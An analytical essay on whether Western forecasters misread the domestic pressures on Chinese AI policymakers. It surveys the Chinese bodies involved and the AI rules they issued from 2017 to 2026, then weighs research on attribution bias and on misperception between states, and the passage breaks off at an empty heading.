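# Do Western forecasts misread the domestic pressures on China's AI decision-makers?

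## Who makes AI policy in China, and what domestic pressures do they face?

China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) includes the rules for companies that offer AI products, the money and computing power that governments provide to the industry, and the positions that Chinese diplomats take abroad. The ruling Chinese Communist Party sets the direction, and several party and state bodies write and carry out most of the detail. Critics often say that Western officials, research institutes and journalists treat China as a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with one set of aims, when they forecast its policy. One of the most widespread misconceptions about the subject, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), is that President Xi Jinping makes every meaningful decision himself. Treating China as a unitary actor does little harm to a forecast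 if Xi does make these decisions, but if he does not, forecasters may be missing domestic pressures that change what the government does, or when.

To test that charge, a forecast has to be a dated claim about what the Chinese authorities will do. "China wants to dominate AI" does not qualify, because no event by a given date could prove it wrong. Sheehan's own suggestion that a draft national AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024 comes much closer, although it was hedged. That period passed, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still had no unified AI statute. Sheehan knows the institutions well, but that evidently does not guarantee getting the date right.

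### The top leadership

Xi leads the party, the state, the armed forces and the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of senior party leaders who settle the largest questions. Sheehan lists cases in which Xi personally intervened in economic and social policy. Xi commented on ministry plans to crack down on private tutoring, cancelled the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, and tied himself to the Zero COVID lockdowns. Sheehan found no such intervention in AI rules up to 2023. State media did not credit Xi with directing the rules, though they often credit him in other fields, and the texts lacked the uncompromising line that usually marks his involvement. Xi had called for safe, reliable and controllable AI in a 2018 speech, but left others to work out what that required.

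This argument rests partly on a lack of public evidence, since Chinese leaders deliberate in private, and it is three years old. Xi has since taken a more visible part. He warned a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. In July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by announcing a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), he called for innovation-driven development and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This doesn't show that he drafts rules for chatbots, but it makes a forecast built on his personal priorities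 more reasonable than it was in 2023.

The party's central commissions sit between the top leaders and the ministries, and bring the heads of several agencies together under a senior leader. Two of them deal directly with AI. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's working office is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Central Science and Technology Commission was created in a March 2023 reorganisation, and Sheehan expected it to deal mostly with research projects and national laboratories, and less with regulation. The commissions publish little about their meetings, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a decision began in one of them or in a ministry.

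The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, issues national plans and sends bills to the legislature, the National People's Congress. In its legislative plan of 11 May 2026, the State Council promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. The legislature's Standing Committee was noticeably less committal in a plan released the same day, which asked the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation for review as circumstances allowed. Chen Lei (2026), in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, quotes both passages, and neither gives a date for the law.

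### The ministries and the provinces

The CAC regulates online content, data and algorithms, and its top priority is controlling information. It has led the drafting of the main binding AI rules since 2021. Companies must file many public-facing AI services with it, and Carnegie counts 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Enforcement has become stricter in 2026. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, the CAC may take down unfiled services, and companion chatbots must pass a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as a million registered users. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against apps that broke the labelling rules, including the video editor Jianying.

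The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, is mainly responsible for economic growth. It has promoted a procedure for checking how new regulations from any department are likely to affect the economy and business confidence. At a press conference on 31 July 2026, its spokesman, Jiang Yi, compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* lists his priorities as research, applications and support for AI companies, along with faster progress towards an AI law. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that he also promised to monitor risks and respond to AI's effects on jobs. NDRC officials publicly supported the law again on 3 November, which suggests the agency has a large part in it, although these statements don't show that it is drafting the bill.

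The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates industry and has an interest in getting Chinese firms to build AI and factories to use it. It supervises a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose specialists have worked closely with the CAC on AI rules. In September 2026 the State Council made the academy's former president, Yu Xiaohui, an MIIT vice minister, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026).

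The minister, Li Lecheng, left that month to become party secretary of Anhui province. According to the career summary in iFeng's *李乐成任安徽省委书记（图/简历）* (2026), he ran a city in Hubei, then that province's planning commission, then the government of Liaoning, before moving to MIIT in 2025. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the legislature voted on 6 November to remove him as minister, and names no successor. Moves like his make it harder to treat ministries as fixed camps. An official who may run a province next has reason to consider more than his ministry's interests, and perhaps also to want quick results.

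The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led AI policy after the 2017 national plan. It set up advisory committees and issued ethical principles through one of them. It then lost influence to the CAC and did not sign the first two major sets of binding rules. Its strength remains research and development, and Sheehan thought its influence might recover as regulators turned to model training.

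Two other ministries work mainly where AI and foreign policy overlap. The Ministry of Commerce handles trade negotiations and export controls, so it is the natural ministry to bargain over chips, minerals and technology transfer. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reported that the State Council appointed Li Chenggang as international trade representative in September 2026. The Ministry of State Security is responsible for counter-espionage, so it has an interest in keeping research and researchers out of foreign hands. Its role in particular decisions is hard to trace. For example, Carnegie cites reports that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek surrendered their passports because they had access to possible state secrets, but it does not identify the agency responsible.

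Provincial and city governments hold much of the money. They offer subsidies, build research parks and run investment funds. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes them as competing for talent and high-technology industry. Liaoning aims to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Provinces can also restrict the industry. Authorities in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based, reportedly screen investors before letting them meet the company's leaders. Carnegie attributes part of the local enthusiasm for AI to officials' wish to attract investment and look competent to their superiors.

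### How a rule normally takes shape

Most of China's binding AI rules are departmental rules, which ministries can issue without a vote in the legislature. Each covers one kind of product or risk. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach.

Sheehan describes AI policymaking in China as a funnel with four layers. A change in the world, such as a new kind of product, creates a problem. Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities determine how officials understand it. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue over remedies, and the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into law. Ideas can also move back up the funnel.

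Inside the bureaucracy, the CAC's rules have usually followed this order:

1. The CAC gets its subject onto the agenda of the Central Committee, the party's wider leadership body, which approves it for regulation.
2. The CAC writes a draft, often with experts from think tanks attached to MIIT or MOST.
3. It publishes the draft for comment. Scholars hold workshops and publish criticisms, while companies lobby more quietly.
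4. It revises the text and brings in other agencies as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in the rule and helps with enforcement.
5. Standards committees write the technical detail that tells companies how to comply.

Carnegie describes the order of the signatures as one measure of a ministry's influence, with consequences for budgets and careers.

The time between public draft and final text has varied. The rules on recommendation algorithms took four months and carried four signatures, those on synthetic media took ten months and carried three, and those on generative AI took three months and carried seven. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that a published draft is decent evidence that a rule is coming and weaker evidence of when. The wording may also change, as it did with the generative AI rules, which were much milder than their draft.

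A national law must go through more stages, first the State Council and then the legislature. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Chen Lei that China's method is to regulate separate fields first and write a unified law once officials understand the technology and its uses. This is a reasoned case for waiting, so the lack of a law does not by itself prove that ministries are quarreling.

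### The main instruments, 2017 to 2026

The dates up to 2022 are Sheehan's.

- July 2017: the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan set the goal of global leadership by 2030.
- June 2019: an expert committee connected to MOST issued eight principles for AI governance.
- December 2020: a Central Committee outline called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
- December 2021: rules on recommendation algorithms created a registry where companies file details of their systems.
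- March 2022: the Central Committee and State Council issued opinions on ethics in science and technology.
- November 2022: rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media, required labels on content that might mislead.
- July 2023: interim measures set duties for generative AI services, with effect from 15 August, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes.
- October 2023: the Global AI Governance Initiative presented China's principles to other governments.
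- March 2025: new measures required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content from that September.
- October 2025: the legislature added provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.
- July 2026: measures on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI arrived together, by the account of Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*.
- July 2026: the NDRC published an action plan for international cooperation, which Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026) summarises.
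- September 2026: the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on civil liability for AI, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*.
- September 2026: the CAC published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills describes as extending to agents and open-source models.
- November 2026: the legislature ratified the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

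### Three domestic pressures

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat or commitment and then not carrying it out. Suppose Xi publicly promises to retaliate against a new American restriction, and Washington then offers a compromise. If people at home would blame him for backing down, he may reject terms he would have accepted if he had said nothing.

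Popular nationalism is nationalist feeling among ordinary citizens, as distinct from the state's nationalist messaging. A ministry might see sound commercial reasons to let a foreign company offer its chatbot through a Chinese partner, but still delay approval because it expects an outcry online. Popular nationalism can raise audience costs, which require an earlier public commitment, but it can also constrain officials who have made no such commitment.

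Bureaucratic competition is rivalry between ministries, or between local governments, for authority, budgets and promotion. If the CAC wants products checked before launch and the NDRC wants them in use quickly, the final rule may be a compromise that neither agency would have written alone, and it may come out months later than either intended.

People who think the top leadership decides can accept that all three pressures exist but deny that they change much. Leaders can censor nationalist anger, word a threat loosely enough to back down later, and end a dispute between ministries with an instruction. Ant Group's cancelled listing shows how abruptly Xi can act. Only cases in which a domestic pressure conflicted with the leadership's known aims can show which view is right. When the CAC tightens a content control that Xi already favours, a forecaster who studied the CAC and one who ignored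 it would make the same prediction.

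## Do people blame others' conduct on character and their own on circumstances?

The actor-observer bias is one reason to expect forecasters to overlook domestic pressures in a rival state. In *The actor and the observer*, Jones and Nisbett (1971) argued that people tend to attribute their own actions to the demands of the situation, but actions they watch others take to those people's lasting traits. A driver who runs a red light may say she was rushing a child to hospital, while a pedestrian who sees her calls her reckless. Applied to governments, the bias would lead an American analyst to attribute Washington's chip controls to pressure from Congress, but a Chinese restriction to Beijing's ambition.

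The social psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett gave two reasons for the difference. The first is that the driver has more information. She knows what she felt and intended, and that she normally stops at red lights, whereas the pedestrian has seen her drive once. The second is that the driver and the pedestrian attend to different things. The driver is looking at the road and the clock, while the pedestrian is looking at the driver.

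Both reasons can be tested. If missing information causes the difference, the actor's friends should show it less than strangers do. If attention causes it, changing what people look at should change their explanations. Michael Storms reported evidence for the attention account in 1973, but later experiments failed to reproduce his result.

### The fundamental attribution error is a separate claim

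Writers often confuse the actor-observer bias with the fundamental attribution error, the psychologist Lee Ross's 1977 term for the tendency to underrate situations and overrate dispositions when explaining what other people do. In the classic test, participants read an essay arguing a side that the experimenter assigned to the writer, then guess the writer's real opinion. If they still infer that the writer believes the essay, they have given the assignment too little weight. The test does not require a comparison with how the writers explain their own conduct.

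Unlike the fundamental attribution error, the actor-observer bias is a difference between how people explain their own conduct and how they explain others'. Someone who blames both strangers' failures and her own on character may be making the fundamental attribution error about the strangers, but she shows no actor-observer bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) confuses the two when it scores language models for the fundamental attribution error by comparing the explanations they choose as the actor with those they choose as an observer.

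The claim that Western forecasters misread China is closer to Ross's fundamental attribution error than to the actor-observer bias, because it concerns whether they understand China correctly, regardless of how they explain their own governments' conduct. Evidence against the actor-observer bias therefore doesn't show that the forecasters read China correctly, though it does remove one popular argument that they misread it.

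### What 173 studies found

In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 173 studies from 113 articles. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports that the average effect ranged from about d = −0.02 to d = 0.095, depending on the statistical model and how explanations were scored. The average was zero after Malle corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more readily than null ones.

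The statistic d expresses the gap between two groups relative to how much individuals vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

A positive d here means a difference in the direction Jones and Nisbett predicted. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. The largest of Malle's averages is 0.095. At that size, two bell curves of equal width share about 96 per cent of their area, and a randomly chosen observer would give a more dispositional explanation than a randomly chosen actor about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

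Textbooks had nevertheless called the bias robust and firmly established. According to Malle and colleagues, authors kept citing a handful of supportive studies for decades, while many studies with null or opposite results never reached the textbooks.

The average was zero because opposite effects cancelled out. The predicted pattern held for negative events and reversed for positive ones. For example, a student who fails an exam blames the hard questions, while his classmates blame him. When he passes, he credits his own ability, and his classmates point to the easy questions.

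The pattern also appeared when the event was hypothetical or when researchers portrayed the actor as highly unusual. Malle and colleagues take this as a sign that some positive results were artefacts of the method. Most studies asked people to rate the importance of personal and situational causes on a scale. In the 20 studies that let people answer in their own words, the average effect was larger, at 0.32. Ten of those studies looked only at people close to the actor, and their average effect was 0.42. This fits poorly with Jones and Nisbett's information account, which implies that closeness should weaken the effect.

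For judging a rival, the difference between good and bad events matters more than the average. An American who regards a new Chinese export restriction as hostile is in roughly the condition where the bias did appear. He would lean towards explaining the restriction by Beijing's aims, while Chinese officials would say that circumstances forced them to impose it. After a Chinese concession, the American would credit outside pressure and the officials would credit their own good faith. An observer who reasons this way can keep a low opinion of Beijing whatever it does, because he treats only its hostile acts as evidence of its character. He would probably expect too little voluntary restraint from it.

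The pattern may not extend from exams to export controls, though. Nearly everyone, including the person who failed, agrees that failing an exam is bad. But a government that restricts exports may be proud of it, and would then have little motive to blame circumstances. Only experiments on how people judge foreign countries can show whether the pattern applies to states.

### How people give reasons

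Besides disputing the size of the effect, Malle thinks psychologists were sorting explanations into the wrong categories. Fritz Heider, who founded this field of research, had separated behaviour that a person intends from events with impersonal causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation, reports Malle's view that researchers then misread this for decades as a distinction between the person and the situation.

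Malle and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two explanations of why a woman yelled at a man: "he broke the window" and "it was so hot outside". The older scheme calls both situational because both cite something outside her. But she had the broken window in mind when she yelled, while the heat may have shortened her temper without her thinking about it. Malle calls the window a reason, meaning a belief or desire on which the person acted, and the heat part of the causal history of her reasons. Causal history also includes personality, upbringing and culture. A man who skips an election because he distrusts every candidate has a reason. If he skips it because he is lazy, his laziness is causal history, since it explains his choice without being something he considered in making it.

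Reasons divide further into beliefs and desires. A speaker can state a belief as fact ("the plants were dry") or as someone's opinion ("she thought the plants were dry"). The second wording suggests that the person may have been wrong.

Malle and colleagues compared this scheme with the older one in six studies. Students recalled things they or others had done, had recorded conversations in pairs, or described real conflicts with partners, friends and parents. Coders then classified every explanation under both schemes. With three more studies from the same laboratory, the data covered more than 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations.

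| Prediction | Average d |
|---|---|
| Actors give more reasons and less causal history than observers | 0.69 |
| When giving reasons, actors cite more beliefs and fewer desires | 0.40 |
| Actors more often state their beliefs as plain fact | 0.45 |
| Actors cite more situational and fewer personal factors | 0.03 |
| Observers cite more stable traits | 0.09 |

The first three differences are reliable, and the last two, which come from Jones and Nisbett, are indistinguishable from zero. The contrast between personal and situational factors was statistically significant in only one study. Only 5 per cent of all explanations cited stable traits, while about two thirds referred to what someone thought, wanted or felt.

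Observers gave more reasons for an actor's behavior when they wanted to flatter the actor, but not when they simply knew the actor well. In the sixth study, students listened to a stranger's story and explained what the stranger had done. Under ordinary instructions, actors gave far more reasons than observers (d = 1.03). When the experimenter asked observers to make the stranger look good, the gap shrank to an estimated 0.20, although they had learned nothing more about the person. The study had only 29 pairs of students, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it suggests that observers can often work out another person's reasons and normally don't try. Beliefs were harder for observers to supply. They matched actors in citing beliefs only in the study of real conflicts, where they knew the person well and, Malle and colleagues suspect, also wanted to be charitable.

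These findings suggest a somewhat different weakness in forecasts from the one Jones and Nisbett would predict. Outsiders may find it easier to say what Beijing wants, such as world leadership in AI, than what it believes, such as that Washington will cut off its supply of chips. Beliefs can change quickly, so a forecaster who sees only the desire may expect a policy to continue even after the belief behind it has changed.

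The strongest of the three results is less helpful to critics of Western analysts. Observers cited more causal history than actors did, and a long rivalry between two ministries would count as causal history. If the pattern carried over to states, foreigners would talk about China's domestic politics more than Chinese officials do, and would neglect the arguments that persuaded those officials. Whether it does carry over is very uncertain, because all the participants were in North America, and Malle and colleagues expect that people in more collectivist cultures may explain their group's conduct much as they explain their own.

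### Later tests

The older hypothesis has since had some support. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, gave 50 psychology students short descriptions of 20 events, such as failing a driving test or donating to Greenpeace. Half the students read them in the first person (the actors) and half in the third (the observers), and each wrote one explanation per event. Observers cited a lasting disposition in 99 of their 455 classifiable answers, and actors in 47 of 458. Actors more often cited a feature of what they were responding to, such as the difficulty of an exam (164 answers, against 87 from observers). The two groups cited outside events almost equally often.

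The differences are sizeable, but the design made them more likely. The events were imaginary and the students answered in their own words, and Malle had also found an effect under both conditions. Different raters classified the actors' and observers' answers, so some of the gap could come from the raters' habits. The statistical test also treated the answers as independent, although each student wrote up to 20. I would not use this one experiment to dispute the pooled results, and it gives little support to a general contrast between character and circumstances.

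*Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* (2021) found mixed results for a clearly negative event, a car accident. Its 360 participants imagined either themselves or a stranger driving, in favourable or unfavourable conditions. The conditions affected how much they blamed the situation only when they imagined themselves driving, which suggests that they gave less thought to a stranger's circumstances. But they did not blame the stranger's character more than their own.

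*Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports three replications of a 2010 experiment on a related belief, that other people are more predictable than oneself. The effect appeared again, but it was considerably smaller than in the original, and it weakened or vanished when the same participants judged both themselves and others. If the same is true of how people explain decisions, analysts who had to explain an American and a Chinese decision side by side might treat them more evenly than analysts who write only about China.

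### From persons to states

These experiments concern individuals, and people may explain a government's actions differently from a neighbour's. Malle and colleagues excluded group actions from their study of conversations because people explain them in systematically different ways from individual actions. Malle returned to the question of how far the concepts people use for individuals extend to groups in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents* (2010).

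Defining the actor is also a problem. Suppose Washington proposes that American and Chinese laboratories test each other's most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, and Beijing refuses. Whether an explanation of the refusal cites character or circumstance depends on who counts as the actor.

| Explanation of the refusal | If the actor is Xi | If the actor is China |
|---|---|---|
| Washington had just tightened its export controls | Circumstance | Circumstance |
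| Nationalist commentators would have attacked an acceptance | Circumstance | Character |
| Two ministries both wanted to run the tests and blocked each other | Circumstance | Character |
| Xi distrusts American promises | Character | Character |

The angry commentators and the quarrelling ministries are outside Xi but inside China. In the right-hand column, "character" means anything internal to the actor. Some psychologists use "disposition" only for stable traits. By that definition, a week of online anger would not count, though decades of popular nationalism might.

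This can reverse the result of a test for bias. A researcher might collect Western articles about the refusal and treat China as the actor. An analyst who carefully described the fight between the ministries would then be scored as dispositional, and so as biased. One who ignored domestic politics and wrote that China was responding to American export controls would be scored as situational and look fair-minded. Treating Xi as the actor fixes the scoring, but it assumes that Xi made the decision, which is part of what critics and defenders of the forecasts disagree about.

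Malle's scheme works better here because it focuses on what the people who decided had in mind. If Xi refused because he expected the commentators to attack him, their anger was part of his reason. If the proposal stalled between two ministries, perhaps no one's reasons explain the refusal. But to apply the scheme, a researcher needs to know who decided and what they were thinking, and Chinese leaders rarely reveal either.

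People may also overlook individual officials simply by thinking of the state as a single mind. Waytz and Young (2011), in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, found that the more people credit a group with a mind of its own, the less they credit its members with individual minds. Earlier research they cite found that people attribute more of a mind to a group when it is cohesive and its members act together. A ruling party that prizes discipline and shows little of its internal debate fits that description well. The result resembles what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the perception of centralisation, the habit of seeing another state's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. A forecaster could make this mistake even while thinking well of China and explaining everything it does as a response to circumstances abroad.

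## Do officials and analysts misjudge rival states in this way?

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) listed fourteen hypotheses about how governments misread each other. He argued that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile and more centralised than they are.

He gave several reasons why officials exaggerate other states' hostility. Some think it is their job to suspect every other state. Others assume hostility in doubtful cases because that seems the safer mistake. People who do not see themselves as a threat also find it hard to believe that anyone fears them.

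The perception of centralisation has a simpler cause. Outsiders rarely know how another government makes its decisions. They see the finished policy and construct a rational explanation for it, even though they know such an explanation would not work for their own government's policies. They therefore underestimate how much of the policy came from internal bargaining, misunderstandings, or subordinates who ignored their instructions. In the late 1880s, for example, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's were carrying out official policy.

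Jervis added that governments often mistake a foreign ministry's position for that of the whole state. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority in Tokyo that favored intervening without it. Agencies other than the foreign ministry write most of China's AI rules, so a Western official who learns about Chinese AI policy mainly from Chinese diplomats could make a similar mistake.

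Jervis supported these hypotheses with historical examples but did not count how often each error occurs. He also warned against calling every wrong judgement a bias. Evidence about a rival's intentions is usually ambiguous, and a view that proves wrong may have had as much support at the time as the correct one. A failed forecast of Chinese policy is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster reasoned badly.

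### Why centralisation fits the question better

Critics say Western forecasts neglect what happens inside China. The perception of centralisation describes this alleged error directly. The actor-observer bias is a poor description of it, because Malle found an average effect close to zero and the result of any test depends on who counts as the actor.

Forecasters' predictions also depend on how coordinated they think China's government is. Suppose the CAC publishes strict draft rules for AI agents, and a month later the NDRC announces subsidies for companies that build them. A forecaster who sees one coordinated strategy would expect both measures to go ahead as written. A forecaster who sees two agencies pursuing their own missions would expect one of them to weaken or delay the other's measure.

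The fit is best for bureaucratic competition. It is weaker for audience costs and popular nationalism, because even a united leadership could fear an angry public. A forecaster who correctly judged how centralised China is could still misjudge its leaders' situation by overlooking that fear.

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) draws a distinction that applies here, between mistakes about a state's motives and goals and mistakes about the realities it faces. When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, officials usually conclude that they misread its motives. Jervis suggested exploring whether misreading the state's situation causes more of these errors than misreading its motives. He did not test this, and he noted that even after the event it is often hard to tell which kind of mistake someone made.

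Analysts can also overcorrect for the perception of centralisation. Another of the 1968 hypotheses is that governments attribute a rival's unwelcome acts to forces inside the rival, and credit themselves when it does what they want. Jervis takes his example of self-credit from the diplomat and historian George Kennan. American representatives in Russia protested to the new Bolshevik government about several of its actions, and when it changed course they believed they had persuaded it. An analyst today might attribute a Chinese export restriction to rivalry between ministries when it was a reply to an American restriction.

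None of this establishes that China is less centralised than forecasters think. Jervis's hypothesis only gives them a reason to check.

### Evidence from real disputes

Older research on these errors studied officials and other political elites. The political scientist Daniel Heradstveit interviewed Arab and Israeli elites in the 1970s and found that they tended to attribute their opponents' hostile acts to character and their own side's to circumstances. He and Matthew Bonham later asked Egyptian elites about American conduct in the Gulf War, when Egypt and the United States were in the same coalition. The Egyptians gave a mixture of both kinds of explanation, according to Iakhnis's summary (2020, *Public opinion and international affairs*).

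Jonathan Mercer applied the same psychology to reputation in a 1996 book about three crises between 1905 and 1911. A reputation is a belief that a state will behave the same way next time, so it depends on explaining the state's past behavior by its character. Mercer argued that observers explain unwelcome acts by character and welcome ones by circumstances. An adversary that stands firm therefore gains a reputation for resolve, while one that backs down gains no reputation for weakness, because observers think circumstances forced it to.

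Mercer also found that allies explained each other's conduct in much the same way as the conduct of outsiders. Iakhnis thinks this result may depend on the period. Britain and Russia shared an enemy in 1909 but little else, and allies with closer ties might judge each other more generously.

These studies examine decisions with real stakes, but they cover few cases, which scholars did not choose at random. Jervis pointed out that historians and political scientists study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurately governments see each other when relations are good. He also doubted that anyone could always establish a state's intentions, even with every record open, but in China's case nearly all the relevant records are closed.

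### What the experiments found

Experiments avoid some of these problems by describing the same event to everyone and changing only who was responsible. In spring 2017, Iakhnis surveyed 1,352 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They all read that an unnamed country had shot down a civilian aircraft, but six groups received different descriptions of the country. They then chose whether to attribute the incident to a technological malfunction, which Iakhnis counted as a situational explanation, or an intentional attack, which she counted as dispositional.

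| Description of the country | Chose intentional attack |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| Not an American ally | 62.7% |
| Ally with a common enemy | 53.1% |
| The same, and had fought alongside the United States | 43.2% |
| The same, and a democracy | 37.2% |
| The same, and culturally Western | 34.1% |

The figures for a non-ally and for an ally with only a common enemy do not differ reliably from the 61.1 per cent in the group that read no description. Respondents apparently distrusted a country they knew nothing about as much as a non-ally, and a shared enemy alone did little to reassure them.

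Answers also varied with respondents' politics. When the country was not an ally, the estimated probability of choosing an attack rose from 49 per cent among the most liberal respondents to 84 per cent among the most conservative. When it was the closest ally, the probability fell from 45 per cent among the most liberal to 34 per cent among the most conservative. An average for "Americans" therefore hides that people reason quite differently about the same event.

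Iakhnis also asked respondents what the United States should do. Holding other characteristics constant, she estimated that 25.5 per cent of those who inferred an attack would support sanctions or military force, compared with 4.9 per cent of those who inferred a malfunction. Respondents chose their own explanations, and anyone who thinks a country deliberately shot down an airliner has good reason to want a stronger response, so this gap does not prove that a biased explanation caused the harsher preference.

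A more important limit for the question about China is that the vignette had no correct answer, so the result shows that people judged countries differently but not that they judged any of them wrongly. A hostile country may be more likely to attack an aircraft on purpose. The choices also left out anything between an accident and a national decision, such as a local commander disobeying orders, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how centralised people think a country is, though it provides a good deal about how suspicious they are of it.

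Governments usually make such judgements in groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as biased as individuals. The biases tested were the tendencies to read harmful acts as intentional, to dislike a proposal because the other side made it, and to take risks to avoid a loss. Giving the group a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people.

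In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and another team found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their estimates less when new information arrived. Group review therefore doesn't by itself make an assessment reliable, though real committees may do better than the experimental groups, which lacked an intelligence agency's files and its practice at reviewing drafts.

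The experiment closest to this subject compared the American and Chinese publics. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) examined how two states can alarm each other with measures that each considers defensive. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review published by the US Army War College, describes its two scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. Respondents in each country thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively.

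The effect was stronger among the Chinese respondents, so this kind of suspicion is not unique to the West. But the data date from 2016, and American opinion of China has since become much worse, then recovered slightly. Abbe cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 71 per cent of Americans viewed China unfavourably, and she suspects Americans might now answer more like the Chinese respondents did.

Suspicion also seems hard to reduce with reassuring facts. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* tested this by prompting respondents to consider economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive forces, or each side's fear of the other. None of these prompts readily softened American and Chinese views of each other.

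### Does it help to try harder?

A common remedy is to imagine the situation from the rival's side, which doesn't require sympathy with the rival's aims. The Quincy Institute's *The Geopolitics of Empathy* argues that it is harder to change a rival's behaviour without understanding where it comes from.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek asked some respondents to consider the other country's perceptions before deciding what to do. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate. According to Abbe, the Chinese respondents took the conciliatory step as a sign of weakness. Casler and Groves, in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, found that imagining the other side's view encouraged cooperation only among Americans with particular partisan leanings.

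Those experiments measured what people wanted to do after the exercise, which doesn't show whether their reasons were accurate. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) measured accuracy directly. She split 839 Americans into two halves and assigned each person one issue, either climate change or illegal immigration. One half rated how far each of nine possible harms, such as physical injury or financial loss, explained their own concern about the issue. The other half guessed how people who were worried about the issue would answer.

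A guess counted as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people could plausibly have given. Landau-Wells compared the guesses with 500 simulated sets of random answers. The guessers as a group beat chance, but only because of those who themselves considered the issue at least moderately dangerous. Sharing that belief roughly doubled or tripled the odds of an accurate guess, and the effect did not simply reflect shared party or ideology.

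People who did not think the issue dangerous often made fewer correct guesses than random answers would have produced. But their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but misunderstood the worried people. Asking participants to consider the worried people's emotions first did not significantly improve their accuracy.

The participants' task was fairly easy because they were guessing about fellow Americans, on familiar subjects, and no one was trying to deceive them. It is harder for an American analyst to work out why Chinese officials worry about relying on American chips. If the result carries over, an analyst who thinks that reliance is harmless will struggle to identify what worries the officials, even if he tries conscientiously.

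Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means looking for evidence of what the other side thinks instead of imagining it. For someone forecasting AI rules, that would mean questioning the people who draft them and reading other agencies' objections, where possible. The advice sounds right, though it is least useful where the information is secret. Governments can also volunteer their own view. In 2020, General Mark Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to dispel fears in Beijing that an American attack was imminent, and Abbe suggests that the call may have helped avert a crisis.

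Abbe also thinks that American habits of thought make the problem worse. She reviews research in which Americans favour simple explanations based on character, while people in China and elsewhere in East Asia consider more of the circumstances. In one comparison of murder reports, American newspapers focused on the killer's personality and attitudes, while Chinese newspapers focused on the situation. In another study, Koreans predicting whether someone would help a stranger considered both the person's past behaviour and present circumstances, whereas Americans largely ignored the circumstances.

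I would be cautious about using this to explain errors in forecasts. Abbe herself cites a comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve mental tasks that found very few differences. The supposed Chinese advantage also did not appear in the 2016 experiment, where Chinese respondents judged the United States more harshly than Americans judged China. Another study that Abbe reviews offers a possible reason. Among people who wanted a quick, definite answer, Americans tended to explain behaviour by the individual's character, and Chinese participants by the group's. Since a foreign state is a group, a habit that helps Chinese observers understand individuals may not help them understand the United States.

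### Would China specialists do better?

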